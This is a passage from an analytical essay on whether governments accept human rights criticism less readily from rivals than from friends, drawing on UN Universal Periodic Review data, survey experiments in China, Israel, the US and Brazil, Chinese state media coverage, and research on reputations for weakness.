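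The measure of severity has a similar weakness, because a polite verb can introduce a very unwelcome request. In UPR Info's original five categories, a request to "consider" a change ranks as less demanding than a request to "strengthen" or "ensure" something. Yet Lane reports that governments accepted only 60% of the "consider" recommendations in the first cycle and 51% in the third, compared with 82% and 87% for the "strengthen" and "ensure" group. Lane cites the political scientists Edward McMahon and Marta Ascherio, who explain that many of the "consider" recommendations touch on deeply held beliefs. For example, Western states have asked African governments to consider decriminalizing same-sex relations.

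The effect of affinity was larger among the most demanding recommendations, where friends and rivals were both asking for specific changes. This may not answer this objection, because the effect could be larger simply because the mildest recommendations were left out. Targets accept almost all of those, so the critic's identity can make little difference to them, and excluding them should raise the average effect.

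So the choice of issues probably explains part of the gap in acceptance, and perhaps much of it. A better test would compare recommendations that ask for exactly the same thing. Many states urge the same target to ratify the same treaty, often in nearly identical words. If the target accepted some of these recommendations and refused others, their content could hardly explain the difference. Azerbaijan's replies to Armenia and Slovakia in 2013 come close to such a comparison, but they are a single case, and Azerbaijan and Armenia were at war.

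### North Korea as critic and target

North Korea has one of the worst human rights records in the world, but it also reviews other countries. In 2021, it urged Australia to end "deep-rooted racism". Haeun Jang and Woo (2025), in *Who gets picked on and why?*, studied its recommendations between 2008 and January 2021 and found that it addressed another state on 111 of the 537 occasions when it could have.

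Jang and Woo separated praise from criticism and tested what predicted each. North Korea had about a 4% chance of criticizing a country whose UN votes were identical to its own, and about a 40% chance of criticizing one at the other end of the scale of voting similarity. For an average country, the chance of being criticized was 5% if the country had imposed no sanctions of its own on North Korea and 33% if it had. Jang and Woo left out UN sanctions, which apply to every member. North Korea did not praise any country that had imposed sanctions of its own.

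The target's treatment of its citizens made no significant difference to whether North Korea criticized it. This is an extreme version of the credibility problem, since an observer can learn almost nothing about the target's conduct from such criticism. A government may be right to ignore North Korea's complaints, and may do so without feeling any need to look strong.

Some of the results are odd. North Korea was more likely to criticize less democratic countries, other things being equal. Cuba was among both the ten states it criticized most and the ten it praised most. Cuba's place on both lists is partly because Jang and Woo counted every recommendation from "consider" upwards as shaming, which could include a friendly suggestion to strengthen a programme. Almost all the states with their own sanctions are also Western countries or their close partners, so the effect of sanctions is hard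 to separate from a general hostility to the West. The effect of voting distance was no longer statistically significant in some versions of the analysis that allowed for a UN inquiry into North Korea in 2014.

North Korea has also become more active. Jang and Woo estimate that its chance of criticizing an average country rose from 3% in the first cycle to 28% in the third. The UN inquiry, which found evidence of crimes against humanity, seems to have persuaded the government to defend itself more energetically, partly by criticizing its accusers.

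North Korea accepted no recommendations at its first review and dismissed most of them as inaccurate or hostile, according to work that Jang and Woo cite. It submitted its final reply four years late, just after the inquiry reported. Jang and Woo also cite Hwang (2021), which found that North Korea's replies vary with its diplomatic ties to the critic, such as embassies and visits between leaders. Terman and Voeten would expect this pattern, seen here in a country with very few friends.

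Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that North Korea effectively rejected 88 recommendations almost immediately at its 2024 review, including calls to end torture and release political prisoners. In its *UN Human Rights Council 58* statement, the UK government regretted that North Korea had accepted none of Britain's recommendations. North Korea appears to have been refusing a hostile critic, but the evidence for this would be stronger if it had accepted the same requests from a country it liked.

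### Later reviews and the American boycott

Terman and Voeten's data end partway through the second cycle, but the overall acceptance rate has changed little since then. Lane puts it at 73% in each of the first two cycles and 75% in the third. According to UPR Info, the 13 countries that completed their reviews in March 2026 accepted 79% of recommendations (2,353 of 2,967).

Lane's breakdown by category shows that governments remain wary of specific requests. They accepted 56% of these requests in the first cycle, 53% in the second and 52% in the third. Over the three cycles, recommendations that ask a government to continue what it is doing rose from 14% of the total to 20%. Lane thinks this may be a sign of progress, since a government that has already acted only needs encouragement to keep going. It could also mean that friendly states have become better at using their speaking time for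 praise. These totals do not distinguish between friendly and hostile critics, so they cannot show whether the effect of affinity has changed.

The United States has stopped taking part, which is a bigger change. In November 2025, it failed to attend its review. Dawn's *US snubs UN meeting on its rights record* (2025) notes that only Israel had done this before. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but took part that October. The Council rescheduled the American review for November 2026, and the United States stayed away again. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls this second absence unprecedented. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesperson, who said the Council "makes a mockery of human rights" and accused it of promoting anti-American rhetoric.

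The United States has also reviewed no other countries since January 2025, according to the advocacy group C-Fam. Scholars have often cited participation by every state as the UPR's main achievement. In a separate paper on states that refuse to cooperate, Lane (2026) argues that this universality has broken down.

The United States refused to hear from its allies as well as its rivals, so its boycott can't be used to compare responses to different critics. But it does show that the research depends on the target state attending and answering. A state that finds criticism from its rivals intolerable may be able to leave the process, and then its allies can't criticize it there either. A similar review of AI pledges would face the same risk.

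### From acceptance to action

Human Rights Watch's *Submission on North Korea’s Implementation of Recommendations* (2025) found "little to no demonstrable progress" on most of the recommendations North Korea had accepted. The exceptions were modest, such as removing derogatory terms for people with disabilities from some laws.

*Beyond promises* (2014), by UPR Info, provides the broadest evidence on what governments do after their reviews. UPR Info's staff assessed 165 countries about two and a half years after their first reviews, using information from governments, private organizations, national human rights bodies and UN agencies on more than 11,500 recommendations. They concluded that governments had implemented 48% of all recommendations at least partly, including 18% fully. The combined rate was 55% for recommendations that governments had accepted and 19% for those they had only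 noted. Terman and Voeten appear to have mistaken the overall 48% for the rate for accepted recommendations.

The total depends a good deal on who provides the information. Lane compares UPR Info's result with a study of 74 countries by the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank. The study found that governments had fully or partly implemented 68% of first-cycle recommendations. It relied on the governments' own reports, written about four years after the reviews, while UPR Info relied mainly on private organizations. Governments had had more time to act when they wrote those reports, but they also had a reason to overstate their progress.

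Governments accept the requests that are easiest to carry out, so the difference between 55% and 19% could appear even if acceptance had no effect. Acceptance may still make some governments act, because they feel bound by a public promise or worry about having to explain themselves at the next review.

A government might receive 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones, and accept 45 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. If over the next few years it carries out 70% of the easy requests and 15% of the hard ones, at the same rates whether or not it accepted them, it will have carried out about 53% of the requests it accepted and 23% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they produce a gap almost as large as the real one even though acceptance has no influence in the example.

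To find out whether acceptance matters, researchers would have to compare requests that were equally difficult and that the government was equally inclined to grant beforehand. Even then, they might not know whether the UPR was responsible. As Lane points out, a government may change a law because a court ordered it to, or because it had already planned to. He criticizes UPR Info for describing reforms in ten countries as direct results of the review without demonstrating the connection. He also found no multi-country study that measured implementation in the second or third cycle.

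Governments at least partly carried out 19% of the recommendations they had declined to accept. Some may have declined because they were unsure they could keep a promise. Others may have wanted to make the change without appearing to obey a particular critic, as Museveni perhaps did in Uganda. If the second motive were common, governments should act on a larger share of the recommendations they decline from rivals than of equally difficult ones they decline from friends. Acceptance rates would then understate rivals' influence.

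UPR Info's records could help test this because they identify which country made each recommendation, and its assessments cover what happened next. Researchers could compare how often governments carried out requests of similar difficulty when the critic was a friend, a rival or a country they had few dealings with. Terman and Voeten left this to future research.

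## What experiments find when the critic is varied

Friends and rivals rarely ask a government for exactly the same thing, so there is some doubt about what the UPR records show. In a survey experiment, a researcher can give all respondents the same criticism and randomly assign which critic's name appears on it. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the critic's identity must be the reason. The researcher can also add a group that reads no criticism and compare each critic's effect against it, a comparison Terman and Voeten could not make.

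These experiments measure only citizens' opinions, but they are still relevant to the theory because a leader's fear of looking weak depends on having an audience. Few of the experiments vary the critic, and even fewer include a rival.

### An American and an African critic of China

For *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016 and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read nothing before answering questions. The other two read that a spokeswoman had criticized women's rights in China, saying "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China." She spoke for the United States in one version and the African Union in the other. Respondents then said how much they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough, and whether they would sign a petition calling for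 improvements.

Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights partly for ethical reasons. China does not allow surveys on more sensitive human rights topics, and honest answers about them could have put respondents at risk. The Communist Party has always presented itself as a liberator of women, so people discuss the subject fairly freely. More than half of the respondents who read no criticism thought there was a problem with women's rights.

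Compared with the group that read nothing, American criticism reduced grievances about women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign the petition by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism had no detectable effect. Gruffydd-Jones directly compared the groups that read American and African Union criticism and found that their grievances differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.021). This comparison is important because one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are nearly the same size.

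So the American criticism caused a backlash, at least in public opinion. Disbelief alone can't easily explain this, because someone who thought Washington was exaggerating had no reason to be happier about women's rights than people who had read nothing. In the earlier Bayesian example, the rival's criticism was weak evidence, but it still made the observer a little more worried.

Gruffydd-Jones thinks respondents saw the criticism as an attack on their nation's standing and defended that standing by thinking of reasons why China treats women well. The effect was stronger among people with more national pride, as this explanation predicts. In 100 interviews Gruffydd-Jones conducted in public places that spring, many people said the United States would make such comments only to attack China. Many also backed their view of women's rights by pointing to progress over the years.

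Respondents may have been reacting to the American critic instead of reporting their views on women's rights, since saying that those rights were inadequate would have meant agreeing with a rival. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that the survey could have recorded brief annoyance, which only long-term field experiments could rule out. The effect was at least as large among young women, the group most committed to equal rights, so it did not come only from people who had never thought about the subject.

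General dislike of the United States does not seem to be the cause either. If anything, American criticism had more effect on people who liked the United States. It also reduced grievances among people who distrusted the American government's policy towards China. However, these attitudes were not randomly assigned, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

The African Union is a neutral body, not an ally of China. It also differs from the United States in wealth, power and familiarity, and in being an organization instead of a state. The experiment therefore can't completely isolate the effect of rivalry. Perceived hypocrisy is one alternative explanation, but the African Union's criticism caused no backlash even though interviewees often called the organization hypocritical too, while accepting that its concern was genuine. A closer test of the theory would attribute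 the same sentence to a spokeswoman for a state on good terms with China, such as Pakistan.

Gruffydd-Jones recommends that neutral states or organizations lead human rights pressure. The experiment supports this as a way to avoid doing harm, but it gives less reason to expect success, because criticism from the African Union did no better than no criticism.

### Blaming leaders instead of the nation

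At the end of the same survey, Gruffydd-Jones told everyone who had read criticism that the spokeswoman had gone on to blame the Chinese government, not the Chinese people, for the state of women's rights. He then asked them the women's rights question again. Among those who had read the American criticism, the backlash had vanished, and the level of grievance was almost identical to that of people who had read no criticism.

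Satisfied and dissatisfied citizens reacted differently to the original criticism, but they answered alike when a new sentence shifted the blame from the nation to party leaders. This makes sense if people were defending their nation, because the nation was no longer being blamed. It makes less sense if they were simply taking their cue from the party they supported, because an attack on that party's leaders should have made them more defensive.

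This design is much weaker than the main experiment's, though. Everyone who had read criticism received the extra sentence, so no group answered the question twice without it. Some of the irritation may have worn off by the end of the survey, or respondents may have guessed what the researcher was looking for. A better test would give the extra sentence to a random half of the respondents before they answered anything.

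The original criticism had already said that the *government* must improve women's rights. If the result is real, a critic has to say explicitly that it does not blame the people, because naming the government is not enough.

Even then, the critic did no better than if it had said nothing. Singling out the leaders may also make them less willing to give way, and they decide whether to comply. For example, an American statement that sets the Chinese people against their rulers might worry the rulers more, even if it offends the public less.

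### Backlash against a friendly foreigner

An Israeli experiment suggests that a foreign critic can provoke a backlash without being a rival, whereas the Chinese results suggest that the critic has to be one. In *Whose critique matters?*, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin (2024) presented Jewish Israelis with criticism of their country from an Israeli, a Jewish American or a non-Jewish American. They also varied whether the critic addressed Israelis or an international audience.

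UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants in the fall of 2021. It used a statement that held Israel responsible for the "dismal condition of the Palestinians" and called on it to act. Only the phrase identifying the critic, such as "As an Israeli", varied.

*Whose critique matters?* (2025), the print version of the article, reports that respondents who read criticism from either American were less supportive of improving Israel's human rights practices than respondents who read none. The Israeli critic did not provoke this backlash, and respondents also agreed more with the criticism when it came from an Israeli. The Jewish American's only advantage over the other American was that respondents thought the critic's intentions were better.

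The United States is Israel's most important partner, so rivalry cannot explain this backlash. People's general dislike of criticism from outsiders fits better, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the African Union is also an outsider in China and its criticism provoked no backlash there.

The two results may both hold if people react badly to types of criticism they have learned to connect with hostility to their country. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, observes that backlash generally appears where governments have presented foreign pressure as an attack on the nation. Chinese officials have done this for decades with American criticism but have had little reason to do it with African criticism. In Israel, the treatment of Palestinians may be so sensitive that almost any foreigner who raises it sounds hostile. This is a guess, since neither experiment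 varied what people had previously heard from their governments.

Respondents considered a statement less constructive when an Israeli critic made it to an international audience than when the same critic made it at home. The audience made no difference to the other outcomes for Israeli critics, or to any outcome for American critics.

Two things limit what the result implies for the theory of shaming between states. The American was a private person who could not withhold weapons or put a friendship between governments at risk, so the experiment removed the main reason a partner's criticism is supposed to work. The researchers also finished their survey two years before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and Menon expects that the war has since hardened opinion.

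Americans can react much like Israelis. In the experiment from Terman's book described earlier, they became more nationalistic when a human rights organization turned its attention to the United States. *Human Rights Shaming, Domestic Activism, and Nationalist Backlash* (Gruffydd-Jones and Terman 2019) reports mixed effects from survey experiments on a nationally representative American sample. Shaming made some groups more likely to say they supported reform, but it also increased nationalism and hostility towards the people campaigning for it. These effects were strongest among Republicans and strongly nationalistic respondents.

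*The End of Shame?* (Albek 2025) cites Terman's book and a study by Greenhill and Reiter as evidence that criticism even from international non-governmental organizations can increase citizens' support for the criticized government. All these results concern private organizations or foreign shaming in general, not rival governments in particular.

### When foreign criticism raises support for compliance

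Foreign criticism can also move opinion in the direction critics want. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then did nothing, cut emissions by 5%, or kept its promise. Half the respondents also read that "many countries" had said the United States should be ashamed. All respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

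| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had done part of what it promised. Almost everyone already disapproved of doing nothing, and a government that had kept its word had a good answer to its critics. A 5% cut after a promise of 25% is harder to judge, and foreign criticism seems to have drawn attention to the shortfall.

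The table also shows that criticism can strengthen a government's incentive to make larger cuts. Without criticism, moving from a 5% cut to a 25% cut would raise the government's approval by nine points. If other countries criticized only broken promises, the same move would raise it by about 30 points. The effect of criticism was smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, but it still lowered Republicans' approval of the 5% cut by 15 points.

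Tingley and Tomz then tested possible government replies. If the government apologized and promised to do more, the criticism of the 5% cut reduced approval by eight points instead of 22. If it told other countries not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States, approval still fell by 16 points. Defiance reduced the loss somewhat among independents and Republicans but increased it among Democrats, while an apology reduced it in all three groups.

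On average, Americans preferred a government that admitted its critics were right, which fits poorly with the idea that the public punishes leaders who give in to foreigners. However, the critics were an unnamed group of many countries, and an apology to China might have been less popular. The apology also came with a promise, and Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept it for long if the government then did nothing more.

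Several differences could explain why these Americans moved towards their critics while Chinese and Israeli respondents moved away. Criticism from many countries at once is harder to dismiss as one government's scheme. Most of the Americans already thought their government should act on climate change, and the critics were asking it to keep its own promise. The scenario was also hypothetical, so respondents had no real dispute with the critics to remember.

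### Allies and adversaries compared directly

In January 2021, Tingley and Tomz ran another experiment, with 2,878 Americans, in which the government always cut emissions by 5% and only the critics varied. One group read that many US allies had criticized the government and that other countries had not commented. A second group read that many non-allies had criticized it and that allies had not commented. A third read about criticism from both allies and non-allies, a fourth read about criticism from "many countries", and a fifth read no criticism.

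Approval fell by 19 points when the critics were "many countries" and by 13 to 16 points in the other three versions. Tingley and Tomz found no systematic difference between allies and non-allies. They conclude that the distinction may be less relevant to climate change than to human rights.

But "not an ally" is a loose description that covers Switzerland and India as well as Russia and China, and respondents may have pictured any of them. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 600 people, and by a rough calculation sampling error alone could make a gap of five or six points undetectable. In the UPR, a typical difference in affinity between two critics changed acceptance by about six points.

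Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022), in *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, made the comparison the theory calls for. They surveyed representative samples of Brazilians in January 2020, when Brazil's nationalist president, Jair Bolsonaro, was under heavy foreign criticism over the Amazon. According to a research brief by Williamson, *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*, about 2,000 people read that another country, randomly described as an ally or an adversary, had criticized Brazil for mismanaging fires and deforestation. They then read one possible reply, such as keeping silent, expressing regret or rejecting the criticism, and said whether they agreed with it.

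Brazilians were no more likely to favour rejecting criticism from an adversary than from an ally, and no more reluctant to express regret. The same was true of strongly nationalistic respondents, who were the most likely to favour rejecting criticism from anyone. Even they mostly opposed extreme reactions such as abandoning international agreements.

In a second experiment with a similar sample, Spektor and colleagues left the critics as "other countries" and varied the wording instead. Some respondents read that the critics had called the Amazon a common good that belongs to all of humanity. This did not change their answers, though one might expect it to infuriate people who care about Brazilian sovereignty.

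The result counts against the theory, but the experiment has weaknesses as a test. Brazil has no rival comparable to what the United States is for China, so the word "adversary" may not have made respondents think of a real enemy. Each respondent also judged only one reply. If 2,000 people were spread evenly over two critics and four replies, each combination had about 250, and a gap of eight points could easily have gone undetected. Everyone read some criticism, so the experiment cannot show whether criticism from either critic was worse than no criticism.

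| Experiment | Subject | Critics | Difference between critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | Women's rights | United States, African Union | Backlash against the United States only |
| Israel, 2021 | Treatment of Palestinians | Israeli, Jewish American, other American | Backlash against both Americans |
| United States, 2021 | Climate change | Allies, non-allies | None detected |
| Brazil, 2020 | Deforestation | An ally, an adversary | None detected |

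The critic's identity mattered in the two human rights experiments but not in the two environmental ones. This may be because people can see the climate as everyone's business, since one country's emissions harm others, whereas the treatment of women or minorities looks more like an internal affair. Another possible explanation is that the human rights experiments gave the critic a specific identity, while the environmental ones used general labels. An experiment in which China and Japan each criticized American climate policy would help to distinguish these explanations.

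### Who would have read the criticism?

Participants in all these experiments saw criticism that they might never have looked at on their own. This could matter because people who seek out foreign criticism may react to it differently from people who avoid it.

In June 2021, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read. One reported that the United States had condemned China's response to COVID-19, another that foreign students in Guangzhou were receiving the vaccine, and the third that monster movies were losing their appeal. Regardless of their answers, Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned them to read either the American criticism or the article about monster movies. Gruffydd-Jones could therefore estimate the effect of the criticism separately for people who wanted to read it and people who did not.

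The US Secretary of State harshly criticized China, accusing it of concealing the outbreak, failing to act against it and letting the virus spread around the world. Just over a third of the respondents (397) chose to read about this criticism. They were less nationalistic than the others, with 62% scoring above average on nationalism, compared with 74% of those who chose something else. Gruffydd-Jones had predicted the opposite, reasoning that nationalists might seek out criticism to be angry about it.

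The criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8 among people who had not wanted to read it. It also made them about 5 points more likely to call China democratic. Among people who had chosen to read it, almost all the effects were smaller than one point.

The average effect in a standard experiment can be misleading. About two-thirds of the sample had not chosen the criticism, so a 3-point rise among them and almost none among the rest averages roughly 2 points overall. There would have been hardly any backlash if only the people who wanted to read the criticism had seen it, but the effect would be closer to the full 2 points if a government put it on every front page.

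The backlash was also mixed. Respondents did not become noticeably more satisfied with how the authorities had handled COVID-19, perhaps because they had lived through it and already made up their minds. The people who had avoided the criticism rallied behind the government, but they also became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into China's early response, including one by the United Nations. Foreign critics might well have wanted such inquiries too, but Gruffydd-Jones suggests that these respondents may have expected an inquiry to clear their government.

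This experiment used only an American critic, so it cannot show whether people would avoid or resent a friendly state's criticism in the same way. Everyone also saw the critical headline when choosing an article, which may have hidden part of the effect. Only about 200 people both chose and received the criticism, so small effects on them would be hard to detect.

Gruffydd-Jones infers from this finding that a critic that fears a backlash may do better to keep its criticism out of the target country's mass media, so that it reaches mainly the people who look for it. But the critic doesn't control the coverage, because a government that wants a backlash can spread the criticism itself. Chinese state newspapers have often reported American criticism that few of their readers would otherwise have heard of.

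### From opinion to decisions

Most of these experiments do not measure the penalty for yielding, *k* in the decision rule discussed earlier. The Chinese respondents in 2016 said whether women's rights were good enough, not whether they would think less of a leader who improved those rights under American pressure. Someone who is satisfied with women's rights as they are may still not mind a leader changing them.

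The Chinese experiment's finding is closer to a rise in *b*, the value of the criticized practice to the government. When fewer citizens want reform, the government faces less opposition at home for keeping the practice. A rival's criticism can therefore make refusal more attractive even if nobody would see a concession as a sign of weakness.

The Brazilian experiment comes closer to measuring *k*, because respondents judged how their government should reply to a particular kind of critic. They objected no more to expressing regret to an adversary than to an ally, whereas we would expect more objection to the former if yielding to an adversary were especially humiliating. But expressing regret is a much smaller concession than changing a policy, so a public that tolerates an apology might still oppose a policy change.

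Public opinion can influence policy even in China. Gruffydd-Jones cites research by Katrin Kinzelbach, who credits public anger over wrongful executions with pushing the government to limit its use of the death penalty. If American criticism reduces public anger about other issues, it may weaken a source of pressure for reform.

Foreign criticism can backfire with a country's public even as its government makes a concession. In March 2015, the Chinese authorities arrested a group of feminist activists and held them for a month without trial. Governments around the world condemned the arrests, and the authorities released the women on bail. Gruffydd-Jones thinks that international considerations may well have contributed to the release. Yet in the experiment less than a year later, American criticism made Chinese citizens less concerned about women's rights. Silence from Washington might have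 been worse for the women in custody, even though it would have seemed the better choice from the survey alone.

How much a public backlash constrains a government also depends on who controls the news. A Chinese leader who wants to grant an American request can try to keep it out of the papers and so limit public resentment. An Israeli or Brazilian leader has less control over the news and may have to grant the request when voters already know about it.

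Leaders also act on what they expect the public to think. They may overestimate how much people would resent a concession, especially if they hear mostly from the angriest citizens. A leader could then believe that *k* is high even though surveys show that the public hardly cares who is asking. Researchers cannot detect this by surveying ordinary citizens. They would have to put the same scenarios to politicians and officials and ask how they thought the public would react.

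## What leaders gain by defying a rival and risk by yielding

Leaders' choices about whether to publicize foreign criticism give some clues about how they expect the public to react. A government has good reason to keep a rival's criticism out of the news if it thinks the criticism will turn people against the government, but it may put the criticism on the front page if it expects people to rally behind their leaders. The Chinese Communist Party controls what its newspapers print, so their archives preserve decades of such choices.

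### What the *People's Daily* chose to print

Gruffydd-Jones published the women's rights experiment together with a study of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper. He used English-language sources to collect 1,337 instances of foreign pressure on China over human rights between 1979 and 2011, ranging from sanctions to simple condemnation, and searched the newspaper for each one. It had reported 228 of them, or about 17%.

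Gruffydd-Jones found that the newspaper was up to 118% more likely to report American pressure than pressure from other Western sources, even after controlling for the type of pressure and whether the *New York Times* had covered it. The newspaper hardly reported non-Western pressure at all. If an American complaint had a 30% chance of being reported, a comparable one from elsewhere in the West would have had about a 14% chance, and one from a non-Western country less than 3%.

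The newspaper's coverage of American pressure also varied with relations between China and the United States. In the 28 days after a geopolitical incident between the two countries, the newspaper reported 419% more American pressure than in other 28-day periods, or about five times as much. The analysis controls for how much pressure Americans were applying, so a rise in actual pressure alone does not explain the increase. Coverage of other countries' pressure did not change. After Chinese leaders or foreign ministers visited the United States, the newspaper reported less American pressure than usual.

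In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Over the following weeks, the *People's Daily* reported old and new American complaints about human rights, including a congressional resolution on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, a subject Chinese media rarely discuss. The newspaper told readers that American conduct in Yugoslavia showed the real purpose of talk about human rights and democracy.

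The paper could also ignore very serious accusations. After deadly violence in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009, most Western governments were restrained, and the harshest criticism came from Muslim countries. Turkish ministers called the Chinese crackdown "genocide". Chinese state media did not report this, but they attacked French and American news organizations for their coverage of the violence. Turkey was not a rival of China, and readers might have found its concern for a fellow Turkic people harder to dismiss. Then again, Beijing may have wanted to protect its relations with Turkey, or the censors may have thought the word "genocide" too dangerous to print, whoever used it.

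The 2008 case is a useful comparison because the critics were more alike. After unrest in Tibet, several European leaders suggested they might skip the Beijing Olympics. Polish leaders were the first to threaten a boycott, and Germany's Angela Merkel joined them, but Chinese state media reported neither threat. They did report a similar but milder statement by French President Nicolas Sarkozy. Pro-Tibet protesters had recently attacked the Olympic torch relay in Paris, and many Chinese people were furious with France. France was no more a geopolitical rival to China than Germany was, so editors seem to have looked for critics whom readers already considered hostile, whether or not they were rivals.

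The treatment of private organizations fits this reading. The *People's Daily* rarely reported their criticism before 2011. After the Arab Spring uprisings that year, the party began to regard such organizations as hostile forces that stirred up unrest, and its newspapers began to report what they said. In January 2012, the *People's Daily* published a surprisingly detailed account of a Human Rights Watch report, including its findings on torture and forced confessions.

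The paper rarely printed such detail, however, reporting only 0.4% of the instances that contained specific new information, such as the names of people who had been tortured. It preferred general complaints and criticism of well-known policies, such as the one-child policy. Vague criticism from Washington was useful to the party, but the party apparently did not trust its readers to dismiss everything a rival said, and well-documented criticism could still do damage.

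### Why print it?

Gruffydd-Jones argues that the party passes on hostile criticism to provoke the kind of backlash he found in his women's rights experiment. But he has no direct evidence of what party leaders intended, and other explanations are possible.

One explanation is that state media report what people will hear about anyway, because they would lose readers' trust if they stayed silent. This is probably partly right, since the newspaper was almost twice as likely to report pressure that the *New York Times* had covered. But it does not explain why the newspaper ignored the Turkish accusation, or why Chinese media publicize criticism that has attracted little attention elsewhere. In 2016, for example, the imprisoned Uyghur academic Ilham Tohti won a human rights prize that even international news agencies barely mentioned, and the state news agency Xinhua denounced it as a "blasphemy".

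Propaganda officials probably don't print foreign criticism to embarrass a leader from a different faction. Gruffydd-Jones points out that the newspaper reported pressure just as heavily from 1992 to 2002, when President Jiang Zemin had few obvious conflicts with his propaganda chief. An official who wanted to embarrass the leadership would also be unlikely to present the criticism as an American plot.

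The articles may have mainly served foreign policy, which is harder to rule out. In a tense month, editors may print American criticism to prepare the public for a tougher line towards Washington or to signal China's anger to the US government. Greater satisfaction with human rights would then be a side effect. Either way, the party would be using a rival's criticism for its own purposes.

In *Hostile Forces*, Gruffydd-Jones (2022) applies the argument to cases from Mao Zedong's crackdowns in Tibet to the outbreak of COVID-19, and concludes that pressure can embarrass China's leaders abroad while helping them at home. In a more recent article on who reads criticism, he notes that the nationalist *Global Times* has published more than a hundred stories about American criticism of China's human rights over 20 years. Leaders outside dictatorships also publicize foreign criticism, and he cites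 Terman's finding that some have referred to it in their campaigns for re-election.

Public anger can also help a government in its dealings with other states. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the 2012 crisis in which China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, from the Philippines. He argues that a wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting.

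These gains from defying a rival are connected to the losses from yielding to one. Once millions of people have read in a newspaper that Washington is demanding a prisoner's release, they are likely to see the release as a concession. A government that publicizes a rival's demand to benefit from the backlash may therefore create a risk in yielding that did not exist before.

### Does backing down earn a reputation for weakness?

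Scholars of war have long asked whether standing firm benefits a country. During the Cold War, the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that if the United States failed to respond to a Soviet probe, it would invite more aggressive ones elsewhere. He worried that the country would lose its reputation for resolve, meaning other states' belief that it will risk war to get what it wants. Leaders have often reasoned the same way, as when President Truman justified American intervention in Korea by saying that a failure to respond would invite aggression in other places.

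Several scholars later looked for such reputations in the historical record and found little sign of them. Jonathan Mercer's explanation is that people tend to attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to its circumstances. When a rival stands firm, they conclude that it is stubborn, but when it backs down, they assume that it had no choice and might well fight next time. On this account, a state can earn a reputation for toughness among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

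Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's actions from whether it had backed down before. They looked at the balance of power and how much the opponent had at stake. If Mercer and Press are right, a government that refuses a reasonable request for fear of looking weak to its rival is making a mistake.

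Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that these scholars missed much of the influence of past behaviour because they looked for it in the records of crisis meetings. When a country backs down, others may conclude that it does not care much about the issue. Later they will say that its interests there are weak, without mentioning the incident that led them to think so. During a crisis, leaders also concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, because they took the opponent's record into account before the crisis began.

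Britain's reputation for weakness, for example, misled Argentina when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had reasoned that Britain had preferred to negotiate ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. He expected that Britain would not fight for a few remote islands, but it did.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then analyzed 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats of force to wars. They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and treated that reputation as fading over ten years. They tested whether other countries were more likely to start new disputes with it, controlling for factors including military capabilities, distance, alliances and how many disputes it had recently been involved in.

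| Recent behaviour | Chance of a new challenge, compared with countries that had not done this in ten years |
|---|---|
| Yielded the year before | More than twice as high |
| Yielded the year before, counting only challengers to which it had not yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory the year before | More than 15 times as high for new territorial disputes |
| Fought and won the year before | About a third lower |

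Disputes of this kind are rare, so even a doubled risk may be small. If a country had a 2% chance of facing a challenge from a particular neighbour in a given year, yielding would raise that chance to a little over 4%. Yielding also continued to have consequences after a new leader took over.

I would not attribute the whole difference to reputation, because countries do not yield at random. Turmoil may lead a government to give in to one neighbour and also attract a second challenge, even if nobody has drawn any lesson from its behaviour. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, yielding still predicted new challenges. That comparison rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, but not temporary weakness. The very large figure for territory may partly reflect unfinished disputes, in which a neighbour that has won some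 land returns for more.

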